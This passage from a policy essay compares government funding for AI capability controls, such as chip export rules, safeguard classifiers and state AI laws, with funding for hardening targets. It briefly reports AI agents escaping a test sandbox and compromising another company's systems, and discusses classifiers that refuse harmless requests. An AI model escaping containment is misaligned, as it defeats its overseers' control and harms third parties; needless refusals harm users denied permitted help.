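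Owners had a financial reason to keep their stations running. The wholesale price reached its limit of $9,000 per megawatt-hour, so a station delivering 100 megawatts could earn $21.6 million in a day, before paying for fuel, which had also become very expensive. But an owner who expected such a freeze once in several decades, or who planned to sell the station before then, could reasonably decide not to prepare. Owners would also have earned nothing extra for the deaths that a working station prevented.

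Texas made winter preparation compulsory in June 2021, less than four months after the freeze and ten years after the earlier warning. The law provides for inspections and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Owners pay for the work and recover what they can through the price of electricity, so most of the cost falls outside public budgets. The grid operator did not order power cuts during the freezes of December 2022 and January 2024. Both were shorter than the 2021 freeze, and Texas had also changed other parts of its power system, so the law is probably only part of the reason.

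## Chip export controls and safeguards on AI models

Chip export controls and safeguards on AI models, two common controls on AI capabilities, cost companies far more than they cost the government. Chipmakers lose sales, and AI companies spend computing power on the safeguards and lose business because of them.

### How a chip licence works

Training a leading AI model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a few chips can run the finished model, according to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*. This makes it much easier to stop somebody from building such a model than from using one they already have. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of more capable AI. He notes that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, so governments could track new production. Chips already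 sold are harder to track.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to certain countries or customers. It tightened its rules on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide for the law firm's clients, explains the new tests. In outline, an exporter now has to do four things.

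1. Rate the chip. The bureau multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its rating is about 15,800.
2. Check the country. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. The new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for buyers with American headquarters.
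3. Check the users. Wherever a data centre is, the exporter needs a licence if it knows that the centre will give companies from embargoed countries access to chips with a combined rating above 12 million. That is about 760 H200s.
4. Apply to the bureau, which can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.

The third test is the main change. Chinese companies could previously rent American chips in, for example, a Malaysian data centre without any chip entering China. The threshold is far below the 10,000 chips that a leading model may need, and data centres that work as a single unit count as one. The test also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after it has bought the chips. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

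Much of the work therefore falls on companies. Overseas data centres that serve customers from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report. Suppliers of synthetic DNA do a similar job when they check who is ordering a gene.

### What the controls cost

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million for all the bureau's work in 2027, more than twice its 2024 budget. Congress has not enacted the proposal.

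The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Even the lower figure is more than 100 times the bureau's proposed budget. Nvidia has also stopped selling the H200 in China itself. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the third quarter, and its forecasts no longer include any, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At that rate, it is giving up just under $10 billion a year in direct sales.

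But lost revenue overstates the cost to Nvidia, which may be able to sell the chips to someone else and otherwise saves the expense of making them. Its acting chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the November rule would not hurt overall revenue because so many customers were waiting for newer chips. If she is right, the rule mostly changes who gets the chips while the shortage lasts. The cost to Nvidia would come later, if supply catches up or if customers in Southeast Asia switch to other chipmakers.

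Nvidia would have lost some of its sales to China even without the export controls. Beijing had been refusing most deliveries of the company's H200 chip. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build up China's own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia. This weakens the argument, made for years by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that the controls needlessly handed a large market to foreign rivals.

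A strict control is cheap for the government to enforce, but it can also mean giving up income. Once the control on H200s was loosened, a deal between Huang and President Trump allowed the government to collect a 25% tariff on those sold to China. If the tariff applied to the full $2.4 billion in sales, it raised $600 million in a single quarter, more than the bureau's proposed annual budget.

It is hard to say how much the controls protect against AI-enabled attacks. They are mainly meant to slow China's military and economic progress in AI, and a criminal who uses a commercially available model needs no chips. The controls also do not block all access to restricted chips. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which American companies may not sell to China. Some of that training may have taken place in data centres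 outside China, a gap that the November rule is meant to close.

### Two years of changes

The government changed the chip rules at least six times between January 2025 and November 2026.

| Date | What the government did | Effect | Who pressed for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up tiers of licences for the whole world | Tighter | The outgoing Biden administration |
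| April 2025 | Halted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to meet earlier limits | Tighter | Members of Congress from both parties |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser | Chip companies and allied governments |
| July 2025 | Told Nvidia that it could sell the H20 again | Looser | Nvidia |
| December 2025 | Agreed to sales of the more powerful H200, for a 25% share | Looser | Nvidia |
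| November 2026 | Extended the controls to remote access | Tighter | Members of Congress and the Treasury |

According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the halt to H20 sales lasted about three months. Nvidia told investors that it had taken a $4.5 billion charge as a result, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. The company had a strong reason to lobby for a reversal, and Huang met Trump shortly before it came.

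Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed his staff to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In July 2026, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Both accounts can be true, since Beijing was also limiting imports. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, after China began to license imports case by case, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

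A scandal probably contributed to the reversal of policy in November. Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The new rule came within days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the bureau must administer it.

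The November rule also formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including a requirement to license exports of the parameters of certain AI models. This may make little practical difference, because the government had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. However, the November rule included no replacement for the licensing requirement.

Trade talks also influence the chip rules. Companies can appeal to a president who wants a deal with China, and he can change a licensing policy without a vote in Congress. The administration used this power to close the remote-access gap before the Senate had passed a House-approved bill to do so from Michael Lawler, a New York Republican.

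### Who wants stricter chip rules

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, backs three bills that would strengthen export controls on chips, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The bills would let Congress review licences for sales to China, require checks on where exported chips end up, and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on Chinese chipmakers.

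Anthropic has a commercial interest in chip export controls, because they hold back its Chinese competitors. *You Can't Export-Control the Future*, an essay on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, argues that the debate confuses national security with protecting established companies. It compares AI to malicious software, which is hard to contain and easy to adapt, and recommends that policy focus on where people use models, by monitoring and securing cloud services and spreading defensive open-source tools.

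The essay is right that chip export controls can't stop someone from misusing a model that already exists. But they may delay the next model that people can run on their own machines, where a cloud service can't monitor its use. Because the two measures cover different attackers, the case for monitoring doesn't justify dropping the chip controls.

### How a safeguard handles a request

Claude Fable 5 is on general sale, so Anthropic relies on safeguards to limit what customers do with it. They cover hacking and biology.

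Such safeguards usually rely on a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. The developer trains it on examples of harmless and forbidden requests. The classifier estimates how likely each customer request is to belong to a forbidden category, and it may also check the answer as the model generates it. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the system blocks the answer or passes the request to a weaker model.

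The company chooses the threshold. A low one stops more attackers but also blocks more students, doctors and security engineers. Redirecting a request is gentler than blocking it, because a customer with a harmless question still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

Anthropic has published figures for two generations of classifiers that guard against the use of its models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both tested on earlier Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a January 2025 paper by its researchers, reports that the first generation added 23.7% to computing and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published a year later, describes a successor that gives every exchange a check that takes little computing and sends only suspicious ones to a more computationally demanding classifier. Anthropic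 put the successor's extra computing at about 1%.

The next table applies these rates to an invented company that spends $1 billion a year on computing to answer 10 million requests a day.

| | Classifiers of 2025 | Classifiers of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Extra cost per year | $237 million | about $10 million |
| Share of ordinary requests refused because of the classifier | 0.38% | 0.05% |
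| Requests refused per day | 38,000 | 5,000 |

Nearly all of these refusals would be mistakes. If 100 of the 10 million requests came from people planning an attack, and the newer system caught every one, 98% of the requests it refused would still be harmless. Screening DNA orders has the same problem, but a specialist at the DNA supplier looks into each flagged order. An AI company could not afford to do that for 5,000 requests a day.

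Average refusal rates don't show who is most affected. Most people never ask about viruses, so the refusals fall mainly on the few who work with them. When Acelas and colleagues tested AI models for checking customers who order DNA, they had to leave out several that often refused the task. The problem is probably worse in cybersecurity, because a defender who wants to know whether a flaw is dangerous asks much the same questions as an attacker. The published rates therefore can't be applied to the cyber safeguards on Fable. Anthropic reduces the problem by offering looser safeguards to security professionals, but it then has to vet those professionals.

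No public budget pays for these safeguards, and in most cases the developer alone decides how strict they are and can later change them. OpenAI reserved the right in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This is another example of the weakest-link problem, since one careless company gives the others a reason to relax their safeguards.

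### What the laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act give such promises some legal force. The two American laws cover only developers of the most advanced models. The EU's broader act bans some uses of AI, sets rules for high-risk systems and places duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, but its rules on "systemic" (large-scale) risk apply only to the most advanced models. All three laws identify those models mainly by the number of operations used in training.

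| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same companies | Developers of models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Test models, assess and reduce serious risks, and protect models from theft |
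| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The two American laws mostly hold a company to its own published plan, so a company with a weak plan can comply easily. They don't limit how capable a model may be or prescribe particular safeguards. The European law goes further by requiring developers to reduce the risks they find, but it leaves much of the method to them.

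If a developer needed 20 extra staff to comply, at $250,000 a year each, which is a guess, it would pay $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for the smallest company subject to all of California's requirements and 0.05% for one with $10 billion in revenue. The larger company could be fined up to $300 million in Europe, but only up to $1 million per violation in California, or 0.01% of its revenue. Governments mostly pay the salaries of the officials who read the reports and investigate breaches.

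### Money and pressure against the laws

The American laws are weaker than the bills that lawmakers first passed. In 2024 California's legislature approved SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and would have let the state sue over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its replacement a year later, SB 53, focuses on publishing and reporting.

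New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

Opponents of such laws are well funded. Leading the Future, a political group that wants national rules in place of state ones, raised $125 million in 2025, nearly twice what Coefficient Giving gave to biosecurity that year. Its main donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

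Companies have also tried to stop the states from acting at all. In 2025 some members of Congress proposed barring state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. Trump then told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. People are now debating whether a federal safety law should override state laws. Amodei argues that the federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, a commentator who often criticises Anthropic, agrees on both points.

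The AI industry is divided over controls. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. Advocates of controls therefore have rich backers too, though Anthropic's gift was less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised. Stockpiles and backup systems may be slow to attract money, but they threaten few companies' profits and have not set off a comparable fight.

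Barnett lists the influence of AI companies among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He considers that influence reversible, unlike the release of a dangerous model, which he thinks is almost impossible to undo. The history of the chip rules supports his view that company influence can be reversed, since Nvidia won several concessions in 2025 and lost ground in 2026.

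### The November 2026 proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Brockman proposed a broader control in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far the most capable systems may exceed human ability. Companies could raise the limits as safety methods improve, but would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports their argument that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. OpenAI says it paused the training of its strongest models in September "at a real competitive cost".

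Altman and Brockman face the same problem as the three hospitals, each of which will pay for a weakest-link defence only if it trusts the others to pay. An agreement solves that problem only if companies can check on one another. Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, name anyone to verify compliance or suggest a penalty.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Jakub Pachocki had proposed a measure called perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text during pretraining, the stage in which the model learns from huge amounts of writing. Lower perplexity means better prediction. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the word that actually came next at position i, its loss over N words is −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, and its perplexity is e raised to that loss. For example, if the model gave three successive words probabilities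 of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely words.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He also raised three objections to basing a limit on pretraining loss, which the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) sets out.

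His main objection is that loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

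Companies could also make their loss look worse without weakening the model, with almost no effort. A cap on pretraining would push them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching a model to act against its developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train, according to Anthropic's reply, as described in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

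Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against a limit based on loss alone. But Pachocki had suggested combining loss with other measurements, so their positions are closer than the objections suggest. Kaplan would add the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are more relevant to danger than loss is, but harder to measure in the same way at every company.

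Anthropic also wants more than a voluntary agreement. Amodei's principles for legislation include testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to keep AI from taking over its own development. Each of these would cost the companies money or slow them down. A limit that specifies no number and has no one to check compliance would do neither, so the companies' support for it is weak evidence of what they would accept in law.

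## Which explanations fit the cases

The five questions about funding have different answers in each of the six cases.

| Case | Who pays? | Who benefits? | Who decides? | When does the benefit show? | Can recipients use the money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster preparedness | Mostly federal taxpayers | Everyone in the protected area | Congress, FEMA, states and towns | At the next flood, if people notice | Slowly, and small towns often lack engineers |
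| DNA screening | Suppliers and their customers | Everybody | The White House for federal grants, Congress for the rest | Hardly ever | Partly, since there are few specialists |
| Software repair | Technology companies and unpaid volunteers | Everyone who uses the software | Maintainers, then each user | Hardly ever | Only as fast as maintainers can work |
| Cyber defence of hospitals, utilities and towns | Mostly the organisations themselves | Patients, residents and neighbours | Boards, councils, states and Congress | On the day of an attack | Often not, without technical staff |
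| Spare transformers | Electricity customers | Largely the same customers | The utility and its regulator | When a transformer fails | Yes, after a wait of two years or more |
| Chip controls and AI safeguards | Chipmakers, AI companies and their customers | Everybody | The president for chips, companies and legislatures for safeguards | The rule shows at once, the prevented attack never | There is little public money to use |

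### Harm that nobody sees

Nobody sees the attack that a chip rule prevents, just as nobody sees the flood that a levee stops, so invisibility alone can't explain why a government would prefer controls to defences. Politicians get credit when they announce a policy, but they can announce a grant as easily as a restriction.

American disaster spending partly supports this explanation, since election records show no reward for preparedness. But Gilens and colleagues cite Arceneaux and Stein's study of a large city hit by severe floods shortly before a mayoral election. Most residents surveyed thought government policy had made their neighbourhood either more prepared or less prepared, and their views were correlated with opposition to the mayor, which suggests that people who have just been flooded do judge preparedness.

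Voters matter less in the other cases. Regulators approve spare transformers. Because companies would bear much of the loss from attacks themselves, they spend billions of dollars a year on prevention, even though they never see the attacks they prevent. The administration tried to end the BRIC preparedness grants although lawmakers from both parties objected, so the lack of reward from voters for preparedness may have made that decision politically safer but did not force it.

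### Shared benefits and small groups

The economist Mancur Olson set out the classic argument about shared benefits in 1965. Ostrom, a political scientist who spent much of her career testing the argument, writes that it soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) gives a political example of free riding: farmers who would all gain from a tariff have little reason to pay dues to an organisation that lobbies for it, because they would benefit from it even if they didn't pay.

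Whether anyone will pay for a shared defence depends heavily on the size of the group. Suppose a service that warns its members of cyberattacks costs $10 million a year and is worth $100 million to its members together. If there are five equal members, each gains $20 million and any one of them would pay for the whole service, but if there are 18,000, each gains about $5,600 and none of them would.

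A large group can still act if it has what Olson calls selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has contributed. A group is also more likely to act if its members differ in size, because the member with the most to gain may contribute alone while the smaller ones contribute nothing. Olson calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small".

The software case fits this explanation closely. Seven companies, most of them very large, funded $12.5 million in grants to secure open-source programs that thousands of hospitals also run. Much more money went into schemes that reserve some of the benefit for those who pay, such as Red Hat's. Grid Assurance does the same with transformers. Small water companies have neither advantage, because there are tens of thousands of them and each has little to gain.

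Bengio and colleagues list ways for governments to change the incentives, including tax credits, advance purchase commitments and liability rules. But shared benefits can't explain a preference for controls, because the benefits of controls are shared too.

### Many decision-makers or one

In a May 2026 essay published by the Knight Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan offer an explanation that does distinguish the two approaches. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies may release.

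Kapoor and Narayanan consider interventions more extraordinary when they restrict activity before any harm has occurred, burden people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypass ordinary government through emergency powers or executive orders. They expect highly extraordinary interventions to work badly for AI. Controls on nuclear weapons are at least partly enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, and rivals can match the leading models within months. A government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to commercial ones, and might end up deciding what research people could publish.

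They propose resilience instead. When worms began to spread across the early internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically, and improved their browsers and patching, while governments did not limit who could own a computer.

They suggest that governments neglect this approach because it needs many bodies to work together. A legislature has to pass laws and allocate money, and agencies have to cooperate, build early-warning systems and get advice quickly to the people who run hospitals and power grids. They think the American federal government is poor at this because it has accumulated procedures and "veto points", stages at which somebody can block a decision. Restricting AI companies needs only the executive, which could invoke the Defense Production Act. It is also "morally satisfying", because the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk.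 They admit the attraction but would rather repair ordinary policymaking. If restriction is the main defence, one breakthrough that makes models cheaper to train could defeat it while society is unprepared.

The chip rules support the claim about executive power. The government changed them at least six times in under two years without needing a vote in Congress. It also placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and later revoked them, as Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University recount in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026). An office that can impose a control on its own can also drop it. Kapoor and Narayanan regard chip controls as a modest intervention, so the rules are a better test of their point about speed than of their point about extraordinary powers.

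The example of the water companies supports the other half of the argument, since states and industry groups defeated the Environmental Protection Agency's plan to check utilities' cybersecurity. Even defences that are built can fail because others have not built theirs. Bengio and colleagues note that after Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but road and rail delays kept airline staff from reaching them.

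Hardening is slow when many bodies must act one after another, but DNA screening and BRIC count against this as a general explanation. The White House imposed the screening condition on research grants without Congress and was still 15 months late. Congress had funded BRIC, and the executive acting alone halted it. Some hardening can also be done by a single order or statute. Texas needed only one law, passed within four months of the 2021 freeze, to make its power stations prepare for winter.

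Having many decision-makers can even help. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) points out that individuals, firms, cities and states can all build resilience without waiting for national policy. Florida, for example, paid for its own local cyber defence programme.

Britain offers a rough check, because a government with a majority in Parliament faces fewer vetoes than an American president. Its October 2026 package gave more to defences than to the AI Security Institute, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect. But this is one budget, and most of the money has only been promised.

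### Companies that lose money and fight back

Olson's theory leads to nearly the opposite forecast, that controls on AI should be hard to pass. If a rule costs a few companies a great deal and helps everybody else a little, the companies will organise against it and the others will not organise to support it.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson developed the idea into a typology based on whether a policy's costs and benefits each fall on a few people or on many. Gustavsson's *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (1980) sets out the typology. *Jim Wilson* (2012), a former student's tribute in The Regulatory Review, gives Wilson's names for the four resulting types.

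| Kind of politics | Costs | Benefits | What the theory predicts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clientelist | Many bear them | A few get them | A quiet arrangement that lasts | Payments to farmers for lost crops |
| Entrepreneurial | A few bear them | Many get them | Rules pass through a crisis or a moral campaign | AI safety laws, compulsory DNA screening |
| Majoritarian | Many bear them | Many get them | Little conflict, and little reason for the issue to arise | Flood control paid from taxes |
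| Interest-group | A few bear them | A few get them | Organised sides bargain, and neither wins for good | Nvidia and Anthropic on chip exports |

The typology explains why, in the disaster records, only relief paid directly to individuals won votes. Such relief is clientelist, while a levee is majoritarian. The typology also explains why the chip rules kept changing. A new ban has a few losers, but lifting it later benefits a few greatly and does harm that hardly anyone notices. Gustavsson makes a related criticism of Wilson, that a policy's category can change with the baseline used to measure gains and losses.

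Wilson thought that entrepreneurial policies could succeed. In the 1960s Congress passed car safety laws over the objections of well-organised businesses. In his account, such bills succeed when a campaign focuses on an "evil", preferably one it can associate with a corporation. Supporters then resist compromise because it would weaken the moral appeal. This is close to what Kapoor and Narayanan mean by "morally satisfying".

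Environmental law is the best-known exception to Olson's forecast. Melnick, in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, describes how campaigners won strict rules against polluters although each citizen had only a small stake in clean air. They learned from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who labelled legislators' votes as for or against consumers rather than trying to organise consumers themselves. This frightened legislators who had relied on nobody paying attention. Campaigners also found allies in business. Melnick calls such coalitions "Baptists and bootleggers", a phrase he borrows from Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they shut down competitors. The bootleggers are usually the junior partners and can't keep a policy going after the Baptists lose influence.

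Olson's and Wilson's forecasts each fit some of the AI controls. Organised companies helped to defeat California's first safety bill, and New York's RAISE Act lost its ban on dangerous releases, as Olson would predict. The chip rule of November 2026 came within days of a scandal over Nvidia's ties to a suspected smuggler, as Wilson would predict. Anthropic gains from export controls that hold back its Chinese rivals, so it may be both a bootlegger and a Baptist, supporting the controls for commercial gain as well as on principle. Compulsory DNA screening has both kinds of supporter, including suppliers that already screen. But there has been no crisis to prompt a law, and nobody has told voters which senators to blame for the lack of one.

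This leaves the simpler explanation that governments favour controls because companies pay for them, while hardening uses public money. The chip controls fit this explanation, but DNA suppliers, Texas power stations and electricity customers also pay for defences that hardly appear in public budgets. The difference between rules and spending matters more than the difference between controls and defences. A rule for water companies meets organised opposition much as a rule for AI companies does, and a grant for either controls or defences competes with everything else a government could buy.

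### Money that recipients cannot spend

Money was spent slowly in every hardening case except perhaps DNA screening, where the shortage of specialists has a similar effect. FEMA held up the BRIC money, open-source maintainers had too little time, and factories could not build transformers quickly enough. Ji and Lohn add that writing a patch is often easier than checking that it works and installing it on fragile, understaffed systems that are never switched off.

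The shortage of skilled people explains slow results better than it explains small budgets, since demand for both BRIC and the state cyber grants far exceeded the money available. But a funder may give less after an earlier grant sat unspent. Low funding also causes some of the shortage, because few people train for jobs that depend on a grant that may not be renewed. The departures from CISA show how quickly an agency can lose skilled staff.

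### Thin evidence

These cases don't fit the explanation that funders are waiting for good evidence that a defence works. Flood and storm protection has decades of favourable studies but still gets far less money than disaster relief. Governments have repeatedly adopted chip controls, though the evidence that they protect anybody from AI-enabled attacks is much weaker.

The lack of evidence matters once somebody questions a programme, as the hearing on the state cyber grants showed. Measuring results from the start would cost little compared with the grants, and would give the programme's supporters evidence to cite when it comes up for renewal.

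### Fear of losing control of AI

Some funders worry more about AI systems that act against the people who made them than about criminals using AI. A hospital's firewall may seem of little use to them, because a far more capable system could find another way in or cause harm through people who trust it. Zaremba writes that the early team at OpenAI thought AI's benefits depended mainly on solving the technical problem of alignment. The OpenAI Foundation now considers solving that problem "only one part of the puzzle".

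This is the most convincing explanation of how charities divide their money. It also shows why comparing funding for defences with funding for capability controls is misleading, because a funder with this fear pays mostly for alignment research, which neither controls capabilities nor hardens targets against attack. Coefficient Giving's largest grants follow that pattern. The Paris Peace Forum (2026), which runs a yearly conference on international cooperation, blames the way funders allocate money more than a lack of it. It estimates that for every $400 invested in advancing AI, about $1 goes to charitable research on AI safety and security, and almost none of that dollar goes to cyber defence.

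Hardened targets can still help against an AI system that escapes. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to LawAI (2026), a legal research institute. Better defences at Hugging Face might have stopped them. Whether any defence would stop a much stronger system is a matter of judgement. Kapoor and Narayanan judge the danger differently from Zaremba's old colleagues. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their earlier Knight Institute essay, they call for resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, and warn that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things much worse. People who disagree on these questions will disagree about the right budget even if they accept the same spending figures.

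The fear explains little about governments. Congress did not let its cyber grants to towns lapse because it was worried about superintelligence.

### Where defences got their money

In Wilson's terms, large electricity companies' funding for spare transformers is clientelist, because each customer pays a little and the company earns a steady return. This kind of funding is the least likely to run short, but it fails for small cooperatives, which have too few customers to share the cost.

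Software repair drew money after April 2026 without a disaster. Before criminals had a comparable tool, Anthropic showed that its model could find and exploit serious flaws, which helped prompt the kind of spending that usually follows a disaster. The companies that responded run the affected software themselves. Ji and Lohn expect such companies to keep investing only up to a point, since they want to limit their liability and protect programs they rely on, and have no duty to secure the country. The pattern of spending suggests that Ji and Lohn are right, because volunteers, who do much of the repair that protects everybody, got a small part of the money.

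Disasters led to the Texas winter law, California's flood bonds and the grants to fire departments after September 2001. Wilson's theory predicts this, and Melnick explains why the effect often doesn't last. He cites Marver Bernstein, who wrote in 1955 that public anger creates a regulator and then fades, leaving the regulator to accommodate the industry it supervises. The people who wrote the environmental laws of the 1970s knew this, so they included detailed standards, strict deadlines and a right for citizens to sue.

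The same precaution partly saved BRIC, because Congress had put the programme into law and twenty states could therefore take FEMA to court. The 2024 framework for DNA screening rested on an executive order, and when a new president withdrew that order, nobody had a comparable way to defend the framework. New Orleans had ample legal authority for its levees, but the work still dragged on for forty years, so a statute protects a programme better from sudden cancellation than from neglect.

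Unlike these defences, grants for small towns and any future money for rural hospitals need a large, unorganised public to ask for protection year after year.

### Attackers who adapt

Healy and Malhotra chose to study natural disasters because they are "stochastic, exogenous events", meaning that they strike at random and nobody in the study causes them. Unlike a storm, a criminal might inspect the defences and attack elsewhere, which affects both what a defence is worth and how a researcher can measure its value.

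Suppose criminals attack 10 of a country's 100 hospitals each year, and 20 hospitals then harden their systems so well that criminals leave them alone.

| | If attacks struck at random, like storms | If criminals choose new victims among the other 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a year | 8 | 10 |
| Yearly risk for an unprotected hospital | 10% | 12.5% |
| Attacks apparently prevented, from comparing the two groups of hospitals | 2 | 2.5 |
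| Attacks really prevented | 2 | 0 |

If funding only moved the harm from protected hospitals to unprotected ones, a researcher comparing the two groups would conclude that the money had worked especially well. The estimates of $7 or $15 saved for each dollar spent come from similar comparisons across counties and years. This problem does not undermine the estimates for floods, but it makes them unsuitable for ransomware.

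Criminals probably don't replace every lost target, because each new victim takes effort. Even so, the returns may follow a different pattern from those on flood defences, which tend to do the most good at first because sensible governments begin with the most dangerous rivers. When attackers can move on to other targets, the first defences may do little for the country as a whole, and later ones may do much more as easy targets run out. This pattern appears in IFP's model of DNA screening. A small pilot programme could therefore look like a failure nationally even if a large one would succeed.

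The balance between attackers and defenders also varies by field. Kapoor and Narayanan note that automated tools for finding software flaws have been free to everyone for years and have mainly helped defenders, who have deeper access to their own systems. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

Recovery measures are the part of disaster research that applies best to AI-enabled attacks, although a saboteur who destroys a transformer may target the spare too. The findings about institutions also apply, since a slow grant office delays funding for firewalls as much as for flood barriers.

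The findings about voters may be too pessimistic. The fire department grants that followed the September 2001 attacks turned a fall in federal preparedness spending into a large rise. Jackson treats the response to those attacks as one model for building resilience to AI. An attack, unlike a flood, has a culprit, but most computer intrusions cause no visible damage, and officials may take months to name a suspect.

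## What mix defence in depth recommends

Defence in depth means using several layers of protection, so that harm occurs only if every layer fails. People often cite it as a reason to fund both capability controls and hardened targets. It is a good reason, but it doesn't mean spending equally on each, and under some conditions it favours putting nearly all the money into one of them.

### How layers multiply

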